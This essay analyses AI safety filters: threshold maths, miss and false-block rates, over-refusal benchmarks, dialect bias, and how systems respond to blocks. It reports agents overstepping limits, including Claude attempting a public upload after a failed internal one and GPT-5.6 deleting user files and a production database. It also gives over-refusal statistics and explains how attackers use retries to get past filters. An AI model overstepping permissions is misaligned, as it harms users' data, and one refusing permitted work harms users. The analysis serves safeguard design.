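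The rule works only if the scores are accurate probabilities, meaning that about 5% of the outputs scored at 5% are bad. Developers often tune filters on test sets in which half the outputs are bad, and the resulting scores are far too high for ordinary use. If only 1% of real outputs are bad, the odds that an output is bad are 99 times lower than on the test set. A score of 95% means odds of 19 to 1 on the test set, but odds of 19 to 99 in ordinary use, which is a probability of about 16%. Without this correction, the filter would block far too many good outputs.

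Each threshold gives one miss rate and one false-block rate. Plotting these pairs for every threshold gives a curve that runs from blocking nothing, which misses every error but makes no false blocks, to blocking everything. Changing the threshold moves a filter along its curve, while better detection moves the curve toward zero on both axes. A common summary is the AUC, the probability that the filter gives a random bad output a higher score than a random acceptable one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

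A filter whose scores separate harmful from harmless messages well can still make many errors if its threshold is badly set. *SITO* (Tuzhykov, 2026), a study commissioned by a software company, tested Tuteliq Detect, a service that screens messages for fraud, bullying and similar harms. On English messages about gambling, the service's risk scores separated harmful from harmless perfectly, yet it recommended no action on 14.4% of the harmful ones. A lower threshold would have caught them without any false blocks in that test.

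Other filters have no good threshold. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) reports that no cutoff gave models both high precision and high recall in detecting hateful tweets. In *FVH-Bench*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested image filters on pictures that help someone do harm without looking harmful, such as forged records. One filter, ShieldGemma 2, flagged 5.6% of the harmful pictures and 5.5% of the harmless ones, so its flags barely distinguished the two.

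If 10 in 10,000 calls are overeager, then at Anthropic's error rates, auto mode's quick check alone would stop about one more bad action than the full pipeline but block about 810 more acceptable ones. Anthropic should drop the full pipeline's reasoning step only if that one bad action would do nearly 800 times as much damage as a false block.

### Per action, per session or per person

A false-block rate that looks negligible for one action can be noticeable over many. If a permission checker blocks 0.4% of acceptable actions and an agent takes 200 of them, the chance of at least one false block is 1 − 0.996^200, or about 55%.

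This assumes that the blocks are independent, which they often aren't. A checker that doesn't recognize a company's cloud storage may block the same upload several times. If false blocks came in groups of four, the average would still be 0.8 per 200-action session, but only about 18% of sessions would contain any. Users in those sessions would face at least four false blocks, far more than the average suggests.

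Converting from sessions to requests has the same problem in reverse. Fable 5's safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions at launch. If every session had 20 requests and the triggers were independent, that would be about 0.26% of requests. But a biologist's requests resemble one another, so the triggers probably clustered in a small number of sessions, and the real share of requests was probably higher.

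The false-block rate depends on the denominator, even when the unit stays the same. In Ji and colleagues' test of auto mode, the 22 false blocks were 20% of all acceptable actions but 32% of those that reached the classifier, because many file edits skipped it. A user cares about the first figure, while an engineer trying to improve the classifier needs the second.

### What a small sample can prove

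Anthropic's 17% miss rate comes from about 9 misses in 52 overeager actions. To see how uncertain that is, one can ask which true rates would make such a result unsurprising. The Wilson interval, which Tuzhykov uses throughout, contains every rate *r* for which the observed share lies within

1.96 × √(*r* × (1 − *r*) / *n*)

of *r*, where *n* is the number of cases. For 9 out of 52, it runs from about 9% to 30%. Auto mode could therefore miss one overeager action in eleven or nearly one in three. The false-block rate is much more certain, because it comes from 10,000 calls. If 40 of them were false blocks, the interval is only 0.3% to 0.5%.

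The independent tests have the same weakness. Yang and colleagues found that Claude Code's checker missed 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions, which gives an interval of about 35% to 72% for the miss rate. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because several actions can come from the same task and so aren't independent.

Finding no errors in a small sample is weak evidence that the error rate is low, as with the 34 acceptable routes in the first section. In the payment fraud test, Tuteliq flagged none of the roughly 115 harmless English messages, so its precision was 100%. But with so few messages, the true false-block rate could be as high as 3.2%. If 1% of real messages were fraudulent, precision could be as low as about 20%, so four of every five flagged messages would be harmless. Zhu and colleagues likewise report no false positives for most of their image filters, but they tested only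 200 harmless pictures.

Misses are harder to count than false blocks. A developer can find the false blocks in the 100,000-output example by reviewing all 1,890 blocks. The 100 misses are scattered among the 98,110 outputs that the filter let through, so a random check of 1,000 of those would be expected to find about one. Reviewing outputs that scored just below the threshold will find more, but it won't find errors that scored much lower.

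Mistaken labels also distort measurements most when errors are rare. Suppose a grader in the same example recognizes all 1,000 bad outputs but wrongly labels 1% of the acceptable ones, or 990 outputs, as bad. A perfect filter would let those 990 through and appear to miss about half of all errors.

Testing two systems on the same cases makes them easier to compare, because the cases on which they agree cancel out. OpenAI compared Images 2.5 with Images 2.0 this way. The share of adversarial prompts that ended in an unsafe picture fell by about a third, from 1.64% with Images 2.0 to 1.09% with Images 2.5, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the percentages alone would be misleading.

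These calculations account only for chance, so a large test can still be misleading if it uses the wrong cases. Language models wrote all of Tuzhykov's messages. Tuteliq caught 93.6% of the harmful ones written by Claude but only 19 of the 28 (68%) written by Qwen, a model Tuzhykov had kept out of the main set. The decision also varied across three runs of the whole test for 3.2% of the messages.

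### Comparing safety layers

To measure how many false blocks one layer adds, a developer has to run the same prompts with and without it. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) reports such a comparison for the image generator OpenAI released that March. In one condition, only the filters on prompts and finished pictures were active. In the other, the chat model could also refuse the request. Each condition received two scores, a safety score for the share of results that did not violate OpenAI's policies and a second score for the share without an over-refusal.

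| Prompts | Safety, filters only | Safety, refusals added | No over-refusal, filters only | No over-refusal, refusals added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From human attackers | 0.955 | 0.971 | 0.941 | 0.856 |
| From automated attacks | 0.969 | 0.975 | 0.899 | 0.830 |
| Realistic scenarios | 0.929 | 0.932 | 0.996 | 0.993 |

On the human attackers' prompts, adding refusals cut unsafe results from 4.5% to 2.9% and raised over-refusals from 5.9% to 14.4%. If both scores cover the same number of prompts, the refusals added about five over-refusals for each unsafe result they prevented. For the automated attacks, they added more than eleven. By the threshold rule's logic, the refusals were worth having only if an unsafe picture did at least that many times as much harm as an over-refusal.

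The realistic scenarios give a much more favorable ratio, about one over-refusal for each unsafe result prevented. But both rates changed by only 0.3 percentage points, and OpenAI doesn't give the number of prompts, so that ratio could easily be wrong. The scenarios also can't represent everyday use, since OpenAI drew them from its safety categories and 7% of them ended in an unsafe result.

The comparison suggests that refusing requests before seeing the picture blocks many allowed requests for a small gain in safety. It doesn't show how many the output filter blocks by itself, because OpenAI tested that filter together with the one on prompts. OpenAI also defines an over-refusal by whether the request was allowed, so a filter that caught an unwanted erotic picture from an innocent prompt would have lowered the score.

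### Over-refusal benchmarks

Researchers usually measure over-refusal with prompts that sound dangerous but aren't. XSTest contains 250 written by people. OR-Bench has 80,000 written by language models, and its hard subset contains the ones models are most likely to refuse. In August 2026, *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) ran these and other sets on six current models. Claude Opus 5 was the only one with many blocks from a separate classifier, so Jordan counted those blocks separately from the refusals the model wrote.

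| Benchmark | Benign prompts | Opus 5, blocked by classifier | Opus 5, refused by model | Other five models, refused by model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 1.2% | 0.4% | 0.4–2.8% |
| OR-Bench-Hard | 1,319 | 17.4% | 6.2% | 7.0–32.8% |
| FalseReject | 1,187 | 13.0% | 15.7% | 15.2–45.2% |

XSTest is now too easy to distinguish between these models. On OR-Bench-Hard, Opus 5 and the classifier together refuse 23.6% of benign prompts, with the classifier making nearly three quarters of those decisions. Reporting only the combined figure would attribute every refusal to the model, but retraining the model to refuse less would hardly change that figure.

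The classifier stops requests before or during the answer. Jordan attributed only four blocks in about 46,000 conversations to filters that acted after a model had finished. Benchmarks of this kind therefore measure refusals and input checks, and provide almost no information about output-side filters.

Even recognizing a refusal is difficult. Many testers search for stock phrases, such as an apology at the start of the answer. That method counted refusals to 32.8% of all Jordan's prompts, including harmful ones, for GPT-5 mini. Two other models that read the answers classified only 20.9% as refusals, because GPT-5 mini often began with a refusal and then answered. For Opus 5, the phrase search found 7.0% and missed refusals written in a more conversational style, while the models found 11.5%. Testers also have to rebuild phrase lists for each language, as *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context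 Refuse More* (2026) did for French and German. That study found that small models refused more often when a prompt invoked legal authority, which is a problem for courts and prosecutors with good reason to ask.

For images, OVERT has 4,600 benign prompts in nine categories. Cheng and colleagues ran a smaller sample on systems from 2023 and 2024:

| System | Benign prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused |
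|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT | 51.7% | 76.3% |
| FLUX1.1-Pro | 35.9% | 54.6% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 48.6% |
| DALL·E 3 for programmers | 18.5% | 57.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 2.0% | 3.0% |

The API version of DALL·E 3 refused fewer benign prompts and more harmful ones than FLUX and Imagen, so it was better at telling the two apart. In the illegal activities category, DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT and FLUX refused more benign prompts than harmful ones. At least one system refused a prompt for a video game scene about planning heroin smuggling routes but accepted one for a picture of real smugglers doing it. Both prompts contain the word "heroin", so that keyword can't explain the difference.

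None of these rates applies to ordinary use, because researchers chose the prompts because they tend to provoke refusals. Cheng and colleagues discarded any that another model didn't refuse often enough. Tests written for other purposes can give a better idea of everyday blocks. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), which tests AI tools for designing interactive stories, reports that Fable 5 blocked four harmless creative prompts as cyber content and that GPT Image 2 refused to draw a map for a game about escaping from a mental hospital. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked for neutral scenes such as a person sprinting on a track. Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no picture for 21.2% of these requests, and GPT Image 2 returned none for 0.3%. The study was about stereotypes, so race and religion came up more than they normally would. Some of the missing pictures may also have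 been technical failures.

### Who receives the false blocks

A filter's average error rate can hide poor performance for a particular group. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) had a language model rewrite 2,400 harmless image prompts in five English dialects and ran them through several text filters. An open-source filter called NSFW-T blocked 15.6% of the prompts in standard American English, 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English, but only 8.0% in Jamaican English. A prompt describing an unmade bed with a laptop on it scored 0.07 for toxicity in standard American English and 0.69 in African American English.

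If 5% of users wrote in Chicano English and the rest in standard English, NSFW-T's overall false-block rate would be 17.0%, compared with 15.6% if everyone wrote in standard English. A developer who tracked only the overall rate would see little sign of a problem, even though the filter falsely blocked that 5% at nearly three times the rate of other users.

Kim and colleagues tested whether the filter was just reacting to unfamiliar text. They added random typos to the standard prompts until these differed from the originals as much as the dialect versions did, and found that typos didn't account for the effect. Training the filter on equal amounts of each dialect removed the effect. They also found that the image generator treated the dialects similarly, which supports checking the finished picture, because it doesn't reveal how the user writes.

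Bias can also appear as missed errors. OpenAI's moderation service caught 30.0% of the harmful prompts in standard English, but the rate was about 3 percentage points lower in African American English and nearly 5 points lower in Jamaican English. It rarely blocked anything harmless, so a tester who measured only false blocks would have seen little of this difference.

Differences between languages need the same care as any other small-sample result. Tuteliq wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless messages written in Ukrainian and 1.3% of those in English. But when Tuzhykov translated English messages into Ukrainian, the rate was only 0.8%. All seven false flags on the original Ukrainian messages were on harmless messages that closely copy a harmful one, and these may have been harder in Ukrainian. The evidence is stronger in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), where a multilingual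 toxicity classifier flagged 39–62% of the harmless test cases in every language and still missed 19–54% of the implicit hate. Its AUC was between 0.52 and 0.64, so in some languages it did little better than guessing.

### Published rates side by side

The table collects rates for filters that this and earlier sections describe, with the cases behind each one.

| Filter | Kind | False blocks | Misses |
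|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, Anthropic's tests | Accident | 0.4% of 10,000 employee tool calls | 17% of 52 overeager actions |
| Claude Code, vague requests | Accident | 19 of 52 authorized actions (37%) | 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions (54%) |
| Codex, vague requests | Accident | 12 of 116 authorized actions (10%) | 78 of 84 out-of-scope actions (93%) |
| Qwen Code, vague requests | Accident | 15 of 49 authorized actions (31%) | 28 of 35 out-of-scope actions (80%) |
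| *Constitutional Classifiers++* | Misuse | At most 0.05% of production traffic, counting all refusals | No rate |
| Fable 5 at launch | Misuse | Under 5% of sessions, including correct blocks | No rate |
| Opus 5's classifier | Misuse | 17.4% of 1,319 OR-Bench-Hard prompts | No rate |
| ChatGPT Images 2.0, prompt and image filters | Mainly misuse | No rate | 27 of 685 bad images from adversarial prompts (3.9%) |

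The misuse filters' rates in the false-block column aren't directly comparable because they were measured on different kinds of prompts. The 0.05% is a share of real traffic, most of it unrelated to any forbidden subject, while the 17.4% comes from prompts selected because they sound forbidden. The same filter could produce both figures. Fable's 5% isn't a false-block rate, as the previous section explained.

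Miss rates are also hard to compare across the two kinds of filter. The 3.9% for Images 2.0 comes from people's attempts to get forbidden pictures, and a filter that recognizes those may still miss a mildly suggestive picture made in response to an innocent request. Auto mode's 17% comes from errors that somebody had noticed, while the rates for vague requests come from errors that often depended on an unstated rule.

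Comparisons within a row are safer. For the vague requests, both rates come from the same agent on the same tasks, so they show how well each checker separated good actions from bad ones. But auto mode's two rates come from different collections, and calculating its precision from them also requires knowing how often the agent oversteps in normal work.

No row gives both rates for an image or text filter on a random sample of ordinary, benign requests, which a buyer of an accident filter would most want to know. Measuring them would mainly require labeling many outputs. If 1% of outputs contained errors, testers would have to label about 5,200 to find as many errors as Anthropic had for auto mode, and the resulting miss rate would be as uncertain as Anthropic's.

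## What should happen after a filter blocks something?

How much an honest user loses to a false block depends mostly on what the system does next. GPT-4o's voice filter ended the conversation, so a user who was falsely blocked lost the rest of it. In auto mode, the agent receives the classifier's reason and looks for another approach, so a false block "costs a single retry", as Anthropic puts it. If auto mode ended the session instead, its false-block rate of 0.4% would cut short more than half of all sessions with 200 acceptable actions, assuming the blocks were independent.

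A response that makes false blocks less harmful also justifies a stricter filter. The best threshold for blocking is *C* / (*C* + *H*), where *C* is the harm from a false block and *H* is the harm from a miss. If a miss does 20 times as much harm as a false block, the threshold is about 5%. If a better response cuts the harm from a false block to a tenth, the threshold falls to about 0.5%.

### Trying again

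When DALL·E 3's classifier judged a finished picture racy, OpenAI resubmitted the prompt with a special flag. An image model like this starts from random noise and turns it into a picture in many small steps. The flag made the classifier steer those steps away from whatever might have triggered it. The user waited longer but got a picture instead of a refusal. If the classifier was wrong, this steering could remove something acceptable, such as a swimsuit from a beach scene. OpenAI said it would keep adjusting its thresholds to avoid lowering picture quality.

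Even a plain retry helps an honest user. Suppose a model errs on 2% of its outputs, and a filter has 90% recall and a 1% false-block rate. The filter correctly blocks 1.8% of outputs and wrongly blocks 0.98%, for a total of 2.78%. If the system makes up to three independent attempts, the chance that the filter blocks all three is 0.0278³, or about 2 in 100,000.

| Out of 100,000 users | One try | Up to three tries |
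|---|---|---|
| Get an acceptable output | 97,020 | 99,792 |
| Get a bad output | 200 | 206 |
| Get nothing | 2,780 | 2 |

The retries give 2,772 more users what they wanted and let through only six more errors, because most of the model's outputs are fine.

Retries help an attacker for the opposite reason. He wants the bad output, so he can keep trying until the filter misses one. If each try has a 5% chance of success, his chance of succeeding within 50 tries is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. A filter that stops 95% of attempts therefore offers little protection against someone who can retry dozens of times.

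The results of real retries are correlated, which makes retrying less useful to honest users. If half of the false blocks in the example came from requests that the filter blocks every time, about 490 of the 100,000 users would still get nothing after three tries. The attacker would also gain less by sending the same prompt 50 times, but he would have more reason to rewrite it. DALL·E 3's steering changes the second try without the user having to do anything. It also moves the picture away from what an attacker wants, so it is safer to offer to everyone than a plain retry.

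A developer can also make retries expensive. According to *Refusals and fallback*, Anthropic's guide for programmers, the company charges for some requests even if the filter blocks them before the model writes anything, to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. Honest users pay the charge too, but Anthropic applies it only to categories where it measures few false positives, which include biology but not cybersecurity.

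### Giving the agent a reason

Unlike an image generator, an agent can respond to a block by changing its plan. In auto mode, the agent receives the classifier's reason and an instruction to find a safer path and not to route around the block. Codex receives a similar instruction. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, it may continue only with a "materially safer alternative" and must otherwise stop and ask the user. OpenAI found that, in its own use of Codex, the agent reached an acceptable solution after more than half of denials.

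Agents need the warning against workarounds because many accidents begin when an agent looks for another route. In one case inside Anthropic, after a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do. An agent that treats a block as one more obstacle to get around could repeat the mistake in a different form.

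Repeated attempts also give the checker more chances to make a mistake. At auto mode's miss rate of 17%, an agent that made three independent attempts at the same forbidden result would get at least one through about 43% of the time, even if it had no hostile intent.

Both products therefore limit the number of denials:

| | Auto mode | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Denials in a row | 3 | 3 |
| Denials overall | 20 in a session | 10 in the last 50 reviews of a turn |
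| What happens at the limit | The user approves actions by hand | The agent's turn ends with a warning |

If auto mode is running without a person to ask, it ends the process. The overall limit of 20 blocks should rarely stop a well-behaved agent, since at a false-block rate of 0.4% it would take about 5,000 acceptable actions to reach it. The limit of three blocks in a row is easier to reach by mistake. A checker that doesn't recognize a company's storage could block three consecutive uploads to it and stop an agent that had done nothing wrong.

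### Asking the user

Asking the user interrupts little work if it happens rarely. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, so asking about every action provides little protection. But users reject 39% of Claude's proposed plans, according to Anthropic. People may read more carefully when they have an opinion on what is being asked. A system that asks only after a block would also ask far less often. At auto mode's false-block rate, a session of 200 acceptable actions would produce about one unnecessary question.

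When a filter guards against accidents, asking the user about a blocked action is very useful. Only the user knows whether she meant "clean up old branches" to include the ones on the server, and she has no reason to lie about it, since the branches are hers. OpenAI says Codex users can overrule its checker by opening a list of recent denials and approving one. The checker can also approve a high-risk action if the user has authorized it clearly enough.

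The user's confirmation is weak evidence for a misuse filter, because a would-be poisoner asked to confirm that his question is for vaccine research will do so. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* accordingly describes no button for overruling the filter. It says users can edit a blocked message and try again, and it directs people with defensive security work to a program that verifies their identity.

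Even when a filter is guarding against accidents, the user's consent may not be enough to lift a block. By August 2026, Anthropic had added a category of actions that auto mode's classifier is designed never to approve, including sending code or passwords to an outside destination. A user who wants to take one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. Companies can add other actions that the classifier must block even when an employee asks for them.

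There are good reasons to block uploads of sensitive data even when the user has consented. Nobody can take back a leaked password, and the data may belong to the user's employer. The classifier also tends to detect permission that the user never gave, and a rule with no exception for permission removes that source of error. The rule will also block some uploads that the user wanted and was entitled to make, but the user can still make those by hand. Someone whose biology question is blocked can't work around the filter in the same way, because they don't have the answer.

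### Falling back to a weaker model

Most requests that Fable 5's filters block go to a less capable Opus model instead. This works well against misuse because, as Axios reported at the launch, Opus 4.8 lacked the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. A student whose harmless question is blocked probably still gets a good answer. Fallback works less well against a model's own accidental errors, because a weaker model will usually make more of them.

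According to Anthropic's system card for Fable 5, the filters triggered a fallback to Opus 4.8 partway through 20.9% of the model's attempts on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work.

| | Score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5, the same model without these filters | 88.0% |
| Fable 5, with fallback | 84.3% |
| Opus 4.8 alone | 82.7% |

If each block had ended the attempt with no credit, Fable could have scored at most 79.1%, less than the older model. Fallback kept it slightly ahead. Fable still lost about 70% of Mythos's lead over Opus through blocks on only about a fifth of its attempts. Perhaps the filters triggered most often on tasks where the stronger model helped most, or perhaps switching models mid-task itself hurt performance.

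A fallback can also outlast the request that caused it. In Claude's apps, the conversation stays on Opus, the weaker model, until the user switches back. The filter may then block the conversation again, because it still contains the original request. The filter checks files, search results and stored memories as well as the user's messages, so one paragraph in an attached document can move the conversation to the weaker model. For programmers who have set up fallback, Anthropic generally sends later requests in the same conversation straight to the weaker model for about an hour. This avoids paying for the same refusal on every turn, but it extends a false block to questions the filter would have allowed.

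Some requests get no fallback. For example, Anthropic blocks attempts to make Fable write out its internal reasoning, which a competitor could use to train another model. A programmer can trigger this block by accident by asking for answers with a field labeled "reasoning". In its guide, Anthropic advises these users to ask for a short explanation instead, which works because honest users need only the explanation.

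### Fable 5's hidden safeguards

Users normally see a notice when Fable falls back to another model. When Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, however, one of its safeguards gave no notice. It applied to people using Fable to develop advanced language models, for example by building training systems or designing chips. Anthropic wanted to avoid speeding up other developers who might not have adequate safeguards, and its terms already banned using Claude to build competing models.

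*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) preserves a passage of the system card that Anthropic has since rewritten. In it, Anthropic said it would make Fable's answers less effective instead of falling back to another model. It would do this by altering the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity or using a slightly retrained version. The safeguard would "not be visible to the user". Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

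AI researchers found the passage within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports objections from open-source developers and from safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that safety was an excuse for monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complained that people developing AI to fight cancer could get worse help without knowing it.

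Anthropic reversed the policy on June 10 and apologized. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes its explanation that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, and that making it robust takes time. Anthropic said an invisible safeguard could be narrower, which let it release the model quickly "with very few false positives". The company told Goldman that users might see more false positives while it refined the new classifiers. It kept the restriction itself. According to *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), it also cited national security, saying it didn't want foreign adversaries to use Claude to improve their chips.

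The retry calculation supports part of Anthropic's reasoning. An attacker who sees each block knows at once to try something else. If the system instead weakens its answers without saying so, he has to test each one to learn whether he has succeeded, so the developer needs a smaller safety margin. The protection is weaker for code, because an attacker can run it and measure the results.

But hiding the safeguard makes each false block much worse. A user who gets a refusal can rephrase the request, complain or use another model, but one who gets a deliberately weakened answer may build on it for weeks because he can't distinguish it from the model's ordinary mistakes. The safeguard in effect adds the kind of errors that an accident filter is meant to catch. Anthropic would also learn less about false positives, because users can't report the ones they don't notice. Anyone outside the company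 would have had difficulty checking its estimate of "very few".

The increase in false blocks that Anthropic warned of seems to have been small or temporary. Requests about developing language models now fall back visibly to Opus 5, and by September 2026 Anthropic counted these requests among the categories with few false positives. It hasn't published false-positive rates for the hidden and visible versions, so the size of any increase is unknown.

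### One filter for both purposes

Developers have good reasons to use a single filter against both accidents and misuse. A filter can block a bad picture or action without identifying its cause, as the classifiers in DALL·E 3 and auto mode do. One filter is also cheaper to run and maintain than two, and improving its detection helps against both problems.

A shared threshold for accident and misuse filters is harder to justify. Suppose 1,000 pictures each have a 1% chance of being suggestive, so about 10 are. If a suggestive picture does 20 times as much harm as a false block, letting all 1,000 through does as much harm as 200 false blocks, while blocking them all causes 990. An accident filter should therefore let them through. But suppose a misuse filter checks 1,000 pictures that each have a 1% chance of containing something 1,000 times as harmful as a false block. It should block them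 all, because letting them through would do as much harm as 10,000 false blocks. With one threshold for both filters, either ordinary users lose hundreds of acceptable pictures or the developer accepts misuse it meant to prevent.

This gap narrows when the response to a block does less harm to the user. If the system regenerates a blocked picture and the user loses only a tenth as much, blocking all 1,000 does as much harm as 99 full false blocks, which is less than 200. The stricter threshold then suits the accident filter too.

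Users can also switch off many accident filters, a choice that developers don't give them with misuse filters. OpenAI trained a model to review code and gave up some recall to reduce false alarms, because people bypass a tool that is slow or noisy. Bypassing is common in Claude Code, where a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off. An accident filter set as strictly as a misuse filter could catch fewer errors than a looser one because fewer people would use it.

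Responding to accidental errors and deliberate attacks in the same way causes the most problems. If the system refuses without explanation and ignores what the user says, a user who asked for a picnic scene gets nothing and may feel accused of asking for something indecent. If the system instead explains each block, allows free retries and accepts the user's word, it helps attackers as well.

A developer could keep one detector and choose the threshold and response according to the request. The system would then have to guess who is asking, and attackers would learn to sound innocent. This matters little if the lenient response doesn't give them what they want. For example, if the system steers a picture toward harmless content, an attacker who pretends to want a picnic scene gets only a picnic scene. Disguised requests matter more when the lenient response is a detailed answer about growing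 a virus, because an answer good enough for a vaccine researcher would also be good enough for a poisoner.

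## Does a more competent model need less blocking?

An accident filter blocks less when the model is more competent, because there are fewer mistakes to catch. False blocks don't decrease, because they come from acceptable outputs, and a more competent model produces slightly more of those.

Suppose a permission checker has the rates Anthropic measured for auto mode, 83% recall and a 0.4% false-block rate, and a new model cuts the error rate from 1% to 0.1%. Out of 100,000 actions:

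| | Error rate 1% | Error rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Bad actions blocked | 830 | 83 |
| Bad actions let through | 170 | 17 |
| Acceptable actions blocked | 396 | 400 |
| All blocks | 1,226 | 483 |
| Precision | 68% | 17% |

Under the new model, total blocks fall by about 61%, and only a tenth as many bad actions get through. But the share of blocks that are wrong rises from about one in three to five in six. A user could easily conclude that the filter had got worse, although it works exactly as before. To get back to 68% precision, the developer would have to cut the false-block rate to about 0.04%.

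The developer can also retune the filter. If the remaining errors look like the old ones, an action that had a 20% chance of being bad under the old model has only about a 2.4% chance under the new one. When a miss does 20 times as much harm as a false block, the filter should, by the threshold rule, block any action with more than about a 5% chance of being bad, so it should have blocked this action under the old model but should allow it under the new one.

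### The break-even error rate

At some point a model makes so few errors that the filter costs more than it saves. The first section's test shows where. As before, *e* is the error rate, *f* the false-block rate, *H* the harm of an average error, *C* the harm of a false block and *K* the cost of one check. With *r* for recall, the filter breaks even when

*e* × *r* × *H* = (1 − *e*) × *f* × *C* + *K*

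Moving the terms with *e* to the left and dividing gives the break-even error rate:

*e* = (*f* × *C* + *K*) / (*r* × *H* + *f* × *C*)

Below this rate, the filter does more harm than good. For example, if running the check 100 times is as bad as one false block, then *C* is 1 and *K* is 0.01, measured in false blocks. At auto mode's rates, the numerator is 0.004 + 0.01 = 0.014. If an error does as much harm as 20 false blocks, the denominator is 0.83 × 20 + 0.004 = 16.604, and the break-even error rate is about 0.084%.

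| Harm of an average error, in false blocks | Break-even error rate | Worth running at 1%? | Worth running at 0.1%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.84% | Yes | No |
| 20 | 0.084% | Yes | Barely |
| 500 | 0.0034% | Yes | Yes |

A tenfold improvement in the model would justify removing a filter that blocks slightly off-color pictures, but not one that stops the model from deleting inboxes. Most of the cost in this example comes from running the check. If the check were free to run, the break-even rate in the middle row would fall to 0.024%, so a cheaper filter stays useful for longer as models improve.

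The formula holds recall, false blocks and harm constant while the error rate falls. A new model can change all of them.

### Fewer blocked pictures

The best published support for the view that a more competent model needs less blocking comes from image generation. In September 2026, OpenAI compared ChatGPT Images 2.0 with Sunburst and Flare, the two models behind Images 2.5, on the same prompts.

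| Result | Images 2.0 | Images 2.5 Sunburst | Images 2.5 Flare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe picture | 75.2% | 77.0% | 79.4% |
| Blocked | 23.1% | 21.9% | 19.2% |
| Unsafe picture shown | 1.64% | 1.09% | 1.41% |

Both new models produced more safe pictures and led to fewer blocks, and these changes were statistically significant. There was no statistically significant change in unsafe pictures shown.

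However, a lower block rate on these adversarial prompts is weak evidence about ordinary requests, such as one for a picnic scene, where accidents are of a different kind and much rarer. The improvement was also uneven. With Sunburst, the block rate fell from 16.9% to 11.9% for hateful content but rose from 87.6% to 89.1% for sexual content, where the share of safe pictures stayed at 10.4%.

OpenAI changed the filters as well as the models. A language model now checks prompts instead of the simpler text classifiers used for Images 2.0, and OpenAI also retrained the monitor. The fall in blocks could therefore come from better pictures, better filters or both.

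### Agents on benign tasks

Agents have a longer record of tests on requests that nobody meant to be harmful. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the company's coding models were more likely to attempt something destructive when they came across edits the user had made mid-task. In response, OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex with a simulated user who kept making conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving them alone. It then tested how well models preserve a user's changes.

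OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) give scores for successive models. A score of 1 would mean the model never destroyed anything it should have kept.

| Model | Score in the GPT-5.5 card | Score in the GPT-5.6 card |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | | 0.83 |
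| GPT-5.6 Terra | | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | | 0.73 |

If the scores are shares of test cases, the error rate fell from 24% to 10% over four models and then rose from 12% to 17% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Within the GPT-5.6 family, the most capable model did best, so competence seems to help when the training is otherwise similar. But Sol did worse than GPT-5.5 despite being more capable. OpenAI had given earlier models extra instructions to be cautious, and it trained GPT-5.6 to work more independently without them. The test puts the user's changes directly in the agent's way, so these rates are far higher than in ordinary work.

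A harder test asks the agent to undo its own changes after a long session while keeping the user's. GPT-5.5 reverted its changes perfectly in 52% of cases, up from 18% for GPT-5.4 Thinking, but the share in which the user's work survived rose only from 53% to 57%.

OpenAI also tested GPT-5.5 on recordings of its own staff's coding sessions. GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5 continued from the same points, and a monitor graded each continuation. OpenAI simulated the responses of outside tools so that nothing real could break. It estimates that GPT-5.5 was slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4 Thinking in several categories, though nearly always at low severity. Severe cases made up 0.01% for both models. GPT-5.5 was more likely to treat existing work as its own, ignore limits on which code it could change, and take action when the user had only asked a question. A permission checker is meant to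 catch these mistakes, and GPT-5.5 made them more often even though it had scored better on the destructive-action test.

According to its system card, GPT-5.6 went further beyond what users intended than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely. Users soon reported serious losses. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) describes an executive who lost nearly every file on his Mac during a cleanup and a developer whose production database Sol destroyed by running tests nobody had requested. The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) attributes the losses to how the model interpreted instructions and permissions.

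The trend then reversed again. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra significantly less likely than Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions in realistic browsing and office settings. Anthropic's models have improved on a similar measure. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's safety document for Claude Mythos Preview, reports a destructive rate of 18–25% for that model, against 40–48% for Claude Opus 4.6. In those tests, the model had to continue from a prewritten opening, so the rates don't apply to normal use.

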